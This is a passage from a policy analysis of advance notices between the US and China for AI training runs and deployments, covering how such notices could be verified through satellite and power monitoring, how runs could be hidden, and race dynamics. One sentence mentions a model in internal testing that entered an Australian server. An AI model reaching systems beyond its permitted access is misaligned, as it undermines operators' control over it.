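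China, by contrast, requires a company to pass a security assessment and register its model before it offers a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The review concentrates on the content the service produces for users, and the rules exempt models that a company uses only internally. The Asia Society analysis finds that Beijing has no body with clear authority to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models. Chinese officials could therefore tell Washington when a new service would open but might know little about whether its model could break into computer systems.

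### The cryptography warning of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The disclosure did not announce a deployment. It is still the best recent example of who hears about a dangerous capability before release, and in what order:

1. In "recent months", according to the joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), the two companies find the weaknesses and promptly tell the US government.
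2. On an unknown date, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learns of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels.
3. On 2 December the NSA publicly calls for faster replacement of older encryption and cites private disclosures by AI companies. Eight technology companies support the call, including Apple, Google and Microsoft.
4. On 3 December the British centre confirms that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms in use.
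5. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI say that the discoveries are theirs.

The companies consulted the government about what to disclose and when. They did not name any algorithms, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Ollie Whitehouse, the British centre's technology chief, would not say whether the threat involved quantum computers. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Whitehouse referred questions about who made the discovery to the NSA.

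The public part of this went badly. On 30 November Anthropic had published an unrelated and impractical attack on newer encryption standards, and many people confused the two. The NSA urged speed on the same day that it and two other agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Cryptocurrency prices plunged, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the danger was.

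Chinese officials had to rely on the same public statements. The companies said that the weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which can replace the vulnerable algorithms. But China has its own encryption standards, including SM2, which relies on elliptic curves, as much Western cryptography does. In 2025 it also began developing its own post-quantum standards. To protect its banks and ministries, the Chinese government would need to know whether the discovery affects SM2 and whether the planned replacements are safe. It would also want to know how long the US government had been aware of the weaknesses, which the companies withheld.

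Washington had strong reasons not to answer. Naming an algorithm would have shown capable Chinese mathematicians where to look. The NSA has an offensive mission as well as a defensive one, and if the weaknesses helped it read Chinese messages, a warning would have ended that access. No realistic notice agreement would have changed this, but one might have produced a short message on 2 December saying that the public call was not prompted by an attack and that the new standards were the remedy. This would have done the United States very little harm and might have spared Chinese officials some of the week's confusion.

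Anthropic had been much more open in July, when its model found a way to weaken HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains the attack in detail and notes that it affected no system in use. The company could publish all the details because nobody needed time to replace a vulnerable system. A full warning is dangerous when defenders do need that time, and a notice between rivals would have the same problem.

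The case also suggests that a release date is the wrong thing to announce if the aim is security. An announcement that Anthropic would release a new model in March would not have shown anyone the need to replace old encryption, and the warning about encryption did not depend on when, or whether, the models came out. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University, suggests that the two governments set up ways to communicate about serious AI incidents and vulnerabilities, starting with designated emergency contacts. This is closer to what the December case required.

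### Fourteen days before internal use

Anthropic has created time for a notice of internal use. In the November essay that also announced the company's training delay, Dario Amodei wrote that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would not use it for research on making future models more capable. He called this an experiment.

The 14-day wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build their successors. Amodei would like the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend. Critics think that 14 days is too short. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) multiplies the 14 days by six future generations of models and arrives at a delay of 84 days. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026)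 is more favourable. Lifland's group of forecasters estimates that a 14-day wait, if developers kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay it by about two months. Both figures are medians of very uncertain forecasts.

Two weeks is generous notice, however. If Anthropic finished training a model on 1 March and told the US government the same day, the model would not begin contributing to its successors until 15 March. In the meantime, officials could read the company's risk assessment or send someone to ask questions. Amodei proposes requiring companies to complete such an assessment every time they begin using a new frontier model internally, so the document would already exist.

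The arrangement has gaps. The wait applies only to research on capabilities, so employees may test the model or use it for other work from the first day. The model that entered the Australian server was in internal testing at the time. Anthropic decides for itself whether a model advances the frontier. The sentence that sets out the wait doesn't commit the company to telling anyone when the wait begins.

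The two weeks' notice would also be much less useful to a foreign government than to the American one. Beijing has no power to inspect Anthropic or to block internal use. It could ask questions through the planned incident channel, or use more of its computers for a competing model, the reaction that advocates of a slower pace most want to avoid. Notice of internal use therefore seems more useful to a developer's own government, at least until the United States and China agree on a common limit.

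### How much warning is enough

Warning time is most clearly valuable when it lets people repair their software. When Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026, it kept the model from the public but gave access to a group of organisations called Project Glasswing, so that they could strengthen their systems against the attacks Mythos made possible. The project later grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries. Fable 5, the safeguarded version of Mythos, came out on 9 June, so the early participants had nine weeks to prepare.

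No Chinese institution took part, and Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Chinese defenders learned from the public announcement that new attacks were likely, but had to wait for others to find the flaws. However, once a supplier publishes a fix for widely used software, Chinese users can usually install it too.

Nine weeks is enough for many software repairs but not for larger changes. More than 100 companies warned in August that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks that use AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Replacing encryption takes years. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish replacing their own in the first half of 2027, whereas Britain's timetable gives its highest-priority systems until the end of 2030. Thirty days' notice of a model's release would cover about a fiftieth of the time left before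 Britain's deadline.

Advance notice of a release date may not prevent surprise. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in 2026, Silicon Valley was shocked at how close it came to American models, as Xiao describes. Bessent later raised the possibility of sanctions against Chinese AI companies. If Beijing had told Washington the release date a month earlier, the shock would have been the same, because the model's quality surprised people. A notice could have reduced the shock only by describing what the model could do.

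Companies would object that release dates are commercially valuable. OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to sell shares to the public, so investors could profit from learning a date early, and every additional official who knows it makes a leak more likely. A rival developer could bring its own release forward or get ready to distil the new model as soon as it appeared. Attackers could also benefit from a notice that a model is unusually good at finding flaws in a particular kind of software, because they would know where to search before defenders had finished their repairs. Without that detail, though, defenders would have little to act on.

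The objection that release dates move is the easiest to answer. Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 21 April. Under the 30-day lead and 14-day validity used in the Russian–Chinese launch agreement, its government could send notice from 22 March, and the developer could release the model at any time through 4 May without another notice. A longer delay would require a new notice, and a withdrawal like that of Fable 5 would require a short report afterwards.

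For public releases, though, a confidential notice adds fairly little to what companies already publish. OpenAI announced publicly in September that Astra was coming and had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, so China received the warning at the same time as American hospitals. Governments could get most of the benefit by asking every developer to make such an announcement a fixed number of days before release, much as countries warn all ships about a missile's impact area. A public warning has to leave out the most sensitive details, but a government would be very unlikely to share those privately with a rival either.

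### Models that anyone can download

Most Chinese developers publish the weights of their models, so anyone can run the models on their own computers, change them, or remove their safeguards without the developer's knowledge. Anthropic could take Fable 5 offline three days after its release, and OpenAI could reserve Astra's strongest abilities for trusted testers. A developer that has published its weights can do neither, because other people already have copies.

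Advance notice is more useful for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because the developer loses control of the model once the weights are published. After that, thousands of people may deploy modified versions, and there is no sensible way to announce those deployments. An agreement would have to require notice before the original developer first publishes the weights, and perhaps before the release of later versions with substantially more training.

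Notice of an open-weight release could also include an advance copy of the model. Giving a foreign government this copy would lose the developer only a few weeks' exclusivity, whereas the developer of a closed model would be handing over its most valuable property. The recipient could test the model against its own systems instead of relying on the sender's description, and could start fixing weaknesses before attackers had the model. It might also use the copy to attack others before the release, so the interval should be short, perhaps two or three weeks.

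This would place the heavier burden on China, whose companies publish most of the leading open-weight models. Beijing might see a demand for early copies as an attempt to obstruct its open models, and MacCarthy and Schonander warn against using the AI talks for such pressure. The United States would also have difficulty complying. It places no restrictions on open-weight models, and *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House largely left open-source developers out when it previewed its testing framework. An American start-up could publish a powerful model before the government knew it had a release to announce.

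## What an AI notice would reveal and whether it could be checked

A government deciding whether to exchange notices with a rival has to consider what its own notices would reveal and whether it could detect omissions in the rival's. The table compares a missile launch with the three AI activities on both points.

| Activity | Visible event | Danger of misreading it | Who controls the date | What the notice discloses | How a missing notice would come to light |
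|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile launch | Hot exhaust, which satellites detect within a minute or so | Very high, because officers have minutes to decide | The government | When and where to watch | Satellites and radars detect the launch |
| Training run | The data centre, but not the run | Low, because there are weeks to ask questions | Usually a private company | The size and schedule of an unreleased model | A leak, or the finished model months later |
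| Military exercise | Ships, aircraft and drones, but not their software | High near foreign forces | The armed forces | The area, dates and forces | Radar, or perhaps never if only software is involved |
| Deployment | A public release, but not internal use | Low | The developer or the armed forces | The date, and perhaps what the model can do | The release itself, or perhaps never for internal use |

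A missile launch is the only one of the four that other states are certain to detect, and announcing it reveals the least. A training run is the least like a launch, and researchers have studied how to check training runs in more detail than any of the others.

### The intelligence value of a missile notice

A launch notice gives foreign intelligence services the date, the launch area and the impact area. They can then send ships and aircraft to the impact area and point radars at the right part of the sky. How much this helps depends on the lead time. An aircraft can arrive within hours, but a ship sailing at 20 knots covers about 890 kilometres in a day. With only the 24 hours' notice that the 1988 agreement requires, a tracking ship has to be in the region already. With the full 30 days that the Russian–Chinese agreement permits, it could cross the Pacific in time.

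Once there, the ships and aircraft may learn how many warheads the missile releases and how fast they fall, and they can record whatever it transmits. They learn this by watching the test, not from the notice, which doesn't give the missile's range, accuracy or payload. START I had separate rules requiring the two sides to share flight data. The concern about intelligence gathering that Alberque and colleagues attribute to China is therefore that a notice helps others watch the test.

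The most useful item in a training notice, by contrast, is the size of the run, which is a fact about the model itself.

### Working backwards from 5×10^26 FLOP

Suppose Beijing received the sample notice of an American run of 5×10^26 FLOP in western Texas. Its analysts would begin with a standard approximation, which *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) also uses:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the total number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model), and D is the number of tokens (the fragments of text it learns from). For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when training corrects the model.

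The analysts need a second equation to solve for both unknowns. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that a fixed amount of computation produces the best model when training uses about 20 tokens per parameter. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) re-examined their work, found some ambiguity in how they had counted parameters, and got a ratio of about 20 with each way of counting.

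With D = 20N, the formula becomes C = 120N². Dividing 5×10^26 by 120 and taking the square root gives an N of about 2×10^12. Beijing would infer a model with about 2 trillion parameters, trained on about 40 trillion tokens.

That inference would probably be wrong, because the rule minimises only the cost of training. Companies also pay to run a model each time a customer uses it, and smaller models are cheaper to run. They therefore train smaller models on far more text than the rule recommends. Meta's Llama 3 8B was trained on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) collected figures for 257 models and found a median of 1,040 tokens per parameter among conventional models with 1 to 10 billion parameters. The best ratio also varies with the training text.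 *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found that 10 to 12 tokens per parameter worked best in its experiments.

The table shows what each ratio would imply for the run in the sample notice.

| Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 2.8 trillion | 30 trillion |
| 20 | 2.0 trillion | 41 trillion |
| 1,040 | 280 billion | 290 trillion |
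| 1,900 | 210 billion | 400 trillion |

The two highest ratios come from small models, and a developer would struggle to find hundreds of trillions of tokens worth training on. Huang and colleagues point out that good text is already so scarce that developers train on it several times. The true figure for a run this large is therefore probably somewhere in the middle, but the range is more than tenfold. It is wider still because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. Reinforcement learning widens it too, since if a third of the 5×10^26 operations went into that, the calculation should start from the other two thirds.

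The figure would still be useful to Beijing, which could compare it with its own largest run and see how much more computation the American developer was using. Beijing could also make a rough forecast of the model's error in predicting text. According to *Neural Scaling Universality*, the avoidable part of that error falls with the sixth root of the computation if developers divide computation well between parameters and tokens, so ten times the computation would cut it by about a third. This forecast wouldn't show whether the model will be able to break into computer systems or design a drug, which is what a rival government would most like to know.

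### Chips, dates and places

The sample notice doesn't include the number of chips, but a reader can infer from the size of the run and its length of about 145 days that it would use 100,000 H100s, or a smaller number of newer chips. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that an AI data centre costs $38 billion to build per gigawatt of computing equipment. Beijing could conclude that the developer had committed roughly $5 billion of equipment and buildings to one model for five months.

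The same calculation would hurt China more. If Beijing announced a run of 10^26 FLOP lasting 100 days, Washington could work out that a Chinese developer had the equivalent of about 29,000 H100s working together, which American export controls are meant to prevent. Each notice would help Washington judge how well the controls were working and where to tighten them. Chinese negotiators would presumably see this at once.

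The dates help competitors plan their own releases. They also help thieves, because a model is worth most to them between the end of its training and its release. In the simulated AI races described in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), the theft of model weights or algorithms was among the most common events in every game. A saboteur who wanted to delay the model would have 145 days to cut the power or damage the cooling.

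A notice that named the test's location would link a particular model to a data centre. Anyone can buy satellite images of a large data centre, but outsiders often don't know who is using it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, writes that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent capacity from larger companies and often keep the arrangements secret. If the location were announced, a thief or saboteur would no longer have to guess which of a dozen campuses to target.

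### Ways to reveal less

The notice could give a range instead of the exact size, such as 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP. Under the 20-to-1 rule, that range covers models with 0.9 to 2.9 trillion parameters, and nobody could calculate the number of chips precisely. However, the developer could make its next run nearly ten times larger without changing the notice, and the recipient most needs to hear about jumps of that size. Narrower ranges, each covering a factor of three, would be a reasonable compromise.

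It could also replace the start date with a range, such as the first quarter of 2027, and leave out the finishing date. This would keep the exact schedule secret, but the recipient could no longer compare the notice with a sudden rise in activity at a data centre. Omitting the location would make theft and sabotage harder, but it would also remove most of the recipient's means of checking, since a photograph can't confirm a run at an unknown site.

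Alternatively, both governments could send full notices to a neutral body that publishes only totals, such as the combined size of all runs each quarter. With only two countries, this would hide little, because each could subtract its own runs from the total to get the other's. It would conceal how a country divided its computation among companies, but only if that country had several large runs at once. The body would also hold the schedules of the world's most valuable AI projects, which would make it a target for every major intelligence service.

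A cryptographic commitment avoids the need for a third party. The sender writes a full notice, adds a long random number and puts both through a hash function, a procedure that turns any text into a short string of characters. Nobody should be able to work back from the string to the text, or find a different text that produces the same string. On 11 January Washington would send Beijing only the string. After the model's release, Washington would send the text and the random number, and Beijing would repeat the calculation. If the strings matched, Washington could not have rewritten the notice since January. The random number prevents Beijing from working out the notice early by putting every plausible combination of date, site and size through the function until one matches.

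In January, however, Beijing would learn only that Washington had sealed something. Washington could seal several notices and later open the most convenient one, so the agreement would have to require it to open every sealed notice by a fixed date. The two sides would also need a hash function that neither suspected the other could break, and they might have to negotiate the choice after the recent disclosure of weaknesses in unnamed algorithms. The method proves only when the sender wrote the notice, so a government could still seal a false one.

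### Confirming a declared run

No early-warning system detects the start of a training run, so the recipient of a notice has to piece together evidence from several sources.

Satellite images are the easiest to get. AI chips produce so much heat that most large data centres have rows of cooling equipment outside or on the roof. Epoch AI identifies the type of equipment and counts and measures the fans to estimate the cooling capacity, how much power the computers inside use and the number of chips. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers implied a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what the building's permit stated. Epoch AI reckons 80 per cent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure.

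The method sometimes goes wrong. Epoch AI at first mistook the condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, and got an implausible estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, although each building can hold tens of thousands of chips.

Suppose Beijing used this method on the Texas site and estimated that it held 100,000 H100s. If that estimate could be off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the site could perform between 3.6×10^26 and 7×10^26 operations in 145 days. That range is consistent with the notice, so Beijing could confirm that the site was large enough for the declared run, but not that the run was taking place. Epoch AI notes that companies may use the same buildings to train models, experiment on them and serve customers. These activities look the same from above.

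Images are better at exposing false claims about construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares photographs of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with its builder's press releases. On 21 April 2025 the company said the steel structures were complete, but a photograph from 3 April shows it had not finished laying the foundations. Images would just as easily expose a government that announced a training run in a half-built data centre. Once a site is operating, however, its exterior hardly changes, and the report finds satellite images poorly suited to tracking activity inside.

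Electricity use reveals more about what a data centre is doing. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at full power and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm. Chips that answer customers' questions do not produce this rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter that reads a data centre's power use at least twice a second. When the operator did not try to hide the training, their method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

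The researchers then tried eight ways of hiding training from the meter. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle worked well. It concealed training in up to 73 per cent of the five-minute samples, but over a full day the meter still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs. In small-scale trials, it also required roughly two to nearly four times as much computation for the same result. These figures are encouraging, but the power readings came from a computer model, and nobody has yet repeated the test on a real data centre. Any other job with a similar cycle would also set off the meter, because it detects only the rhythm.

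A sensor inside the building can do better. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded the current while the chip was answering queries or idle. His software then flagged any current pattern that didn't match those recordings. In a day of recordings, it caught all 188 training episodes he had hidden among ordinary work, with a median delay of three seconds.

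This depends on reference recordings that contain no hidden training. When Kimpson slipped a minute and a half of training into the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm's sensitivity, the software missed every sample of one kind of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. An inspector would have to be certain that the operator wasn't training anything during those recordings, which is what the inspector is there to find out. The experiment also used one chip and a model of 168 million parameters, far smaller than anything that would need a notice.

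Meters and sensors would be most useful at sites for which nobody has sent a notice. If a company said that a data centre only served customers, a steady training rhythm would contradict it. At a declared site, meters and sensors would confirm that training was going on, and the total electricity used would set an upper limit on its size, but inspectors would need the developer's own records to tell which model the company was training. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists methods for proving what a training run consisted of without handing over the model, though it describes the methods for monitoring known sites as unfinished.

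Someone has to install all of this equipment. A power meter on the input cable requires no trust in the operator's staff, but a foreign government would still need physical access to the cable. The launch agreements never required such access, and Scher and colleagues admit that verification under their own draft treaty might leak sensitive information.

### Finding a run that nobody declared

An undeclared run could take place at a known site or a hidden one. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, studied how small a data centre must be to escape detection by outsiders. They cite a test in which software analysing satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts, enough power for about 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones. The table lists their findings and the time each site would need to reach two possible thresholds, assuming the same speed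 per chip as in the sample notice.

| Size of site, in H100s | Can outsiders find it? | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Yes, unless the owner goes to great trouble to hide it | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | Mostly, if the owner doesn't hide it | 29 days | 10 months |
| 1,000 | With difficulty, because hospitals and hotels have similar cooling | 10 months | 8 years |
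| 100 | Hardly, because it fits in a shipping container | 8 years | 79 years |

A cheat would need to run a hidden site of 10,000 chips for most of a year to reach a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but only for a month to reach the European threshold of 10^25. With a low threshold, a cheat could therefore break the rule using a smaller, better-hidden site. Negotiators might reasonably set the threshold low anyway and accept that they could check compliance only for the largest runs.

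Koopmanschap and Barten conclude, however, that nobody can fully rule out deliberately concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Such a site would need its own electricity, since a load of 130 megawatts would stand out in a utility's records. This is possible. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce power on that scale. They also expect spies, leaks and whistleblowers to reveal some secret projects, and a site with 100,000 chips needs many builders and engineers who might talk.

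Investigators can also use chip records to trace chips instead of searching for buildings, because a handful of companies make nearly all advanced AI chips and their most important components. Epoch AI has counted 20.2 million chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Those chips would be enough for ten runs like the one in the sample notice at once, though it is very unlikely that anyone has them all in one place. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest also asking the suppliers of a data centre's other specialised parts, but warn that developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many small sites. A search for large buildings would miss such a run.

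China could check an American notice fairly well from public sources, while the United States would depend much more on its intelligence agencies to check a Chinese one. Epoch AI estimates that its public database covers 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a wide margin of error, and most of the sites in it are American. American local governments often put building and air-quality permits online, and American companies promote their new sites to investors.

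If neither satellites nor informants revealed the run, outsiders would first learn of it from the finished model. Even then they could not be sure that a notice had been due, because better methods or distillation might explain the model's quality. A government accused of failing to send a notice could reply that the run had stayed below the threshold.

### Would notices speed up a race?

Even an accurate notice might do harm if it alarmed the side that was behind. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models this argument mathematically. One laboratory finds that its model has a dangerous ability and decides whether to warn the public, and a rival then decides whether to speed up. The warning contains no technical details, but dangerous abilities turn up more often in advanced projects, so the rival infers that the laboratory has probably made progress. It speeds up if that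 progress seems likely enough to justify the added risk. Advanced laboratories keep quiet more often because they lose the most from being chased, and a rival that understands this treats each warning as weaker evidence of progress.

A duty to give notice would remove that last effect. In Ding's model, a rival who knew that every laboratory had to report would take each report at face value. If the average report made it worth speeding up, the rival would do so every time, whereas after a voluntary warning it may do so only some of the time. This weakens the case for compulsory notices. A confidential channel helps somewhat in the model, because some advanced laboratories use it instead of warning the public, and each public warning then provokes less pursuit. But a notice between governments goes straight to the rival, so keeping it confidential would not have that benefit.

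Ding's model also leaves out the main advantage of notices, which is that a rival could slow down on learning that the other side is doing less than it had feared. In the model, the rival can only keep to its planned pace or go faster.

That fear can do harm. Albert Einstein, who had urged the American government to look into atomic weapons, said after the war that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites his regret and models two states competing to build a dangerous technology, where each can go faster by neglecting safety. The states compete less if they learn that they are far apart, which lowers the risk of disaster, but they cut corners if they learn that they are close. On average, openness is safer than secrecy in the model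 unless a small lead is nearly enough to decide the race.

Amodei's estimate of the American lead, at most six to twelve months, could mean the rivals are close or far apart, depending on what a few months are worth. If a few months' lead only means better products for a while, openness is the better choice under the model. If models soon do most of the work of building their successors, a few months might decide who wins, and openness would be more dangerous. The people most worried about AI tend to expect the second outcome, so they have the most reason to hesitate over notices.

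Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, ask when two rivals would stop racing. In their model, going further raises the chance of a disaster that ruins both, and beyond some point each would rather stop, provided the other does. If each can see at once that the other has stopped, both stop in time. If they learn this too slowly, they may race until disaster strikes. Better monitoring does not always help, because when the two trust each other only moderately, it can tempt each to wait for proof that the other has stopped instead of stopping first.

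Training notices are badly suited to showing restraint because they announce only the start of a run. A government that gave up large training runs would send no notices, and its rival could not tell whether it had stopped or was hiding its runs. The agreement could require a regular statement that no run above the threshold was under way, but the rival would have to check that too.

There is little evidence of how companies actually respond to news of a rival's progress. Ding cites OpenAI's own account that it started work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Such news can evidently prompt a company to compete. But OpenAI was responding to a rumour, and companies and governments have to rely on rumours when they receive no notice. Ding also concedes that public records can't establish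 whether Anthropic's announcement of Mythos changed OpenAI's release plans.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested people in a short, simplified race and linked unsafe choices to falling behind. If governments behave the same way, a notice is riskiest when it shows the receiving government to be behind. However, the main findings came from exploratory analysis, and the experiment did not vary how much the players knew about each other, leaving the effects of transparency to later work.

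No government has received a training notice from a rival, so all of this evidence is indirect. It gives more reason to worry about a detailed notice at the start of a run, when the recipient still has months to respond, than about one the sender opens after the model's release. The later notice can't prompt anyone to hurry during the run, but it can still correct the recipient's estimates before the recipient plans its next run. By then the recipient can also try the model and judge whether the declared figures are plausible.
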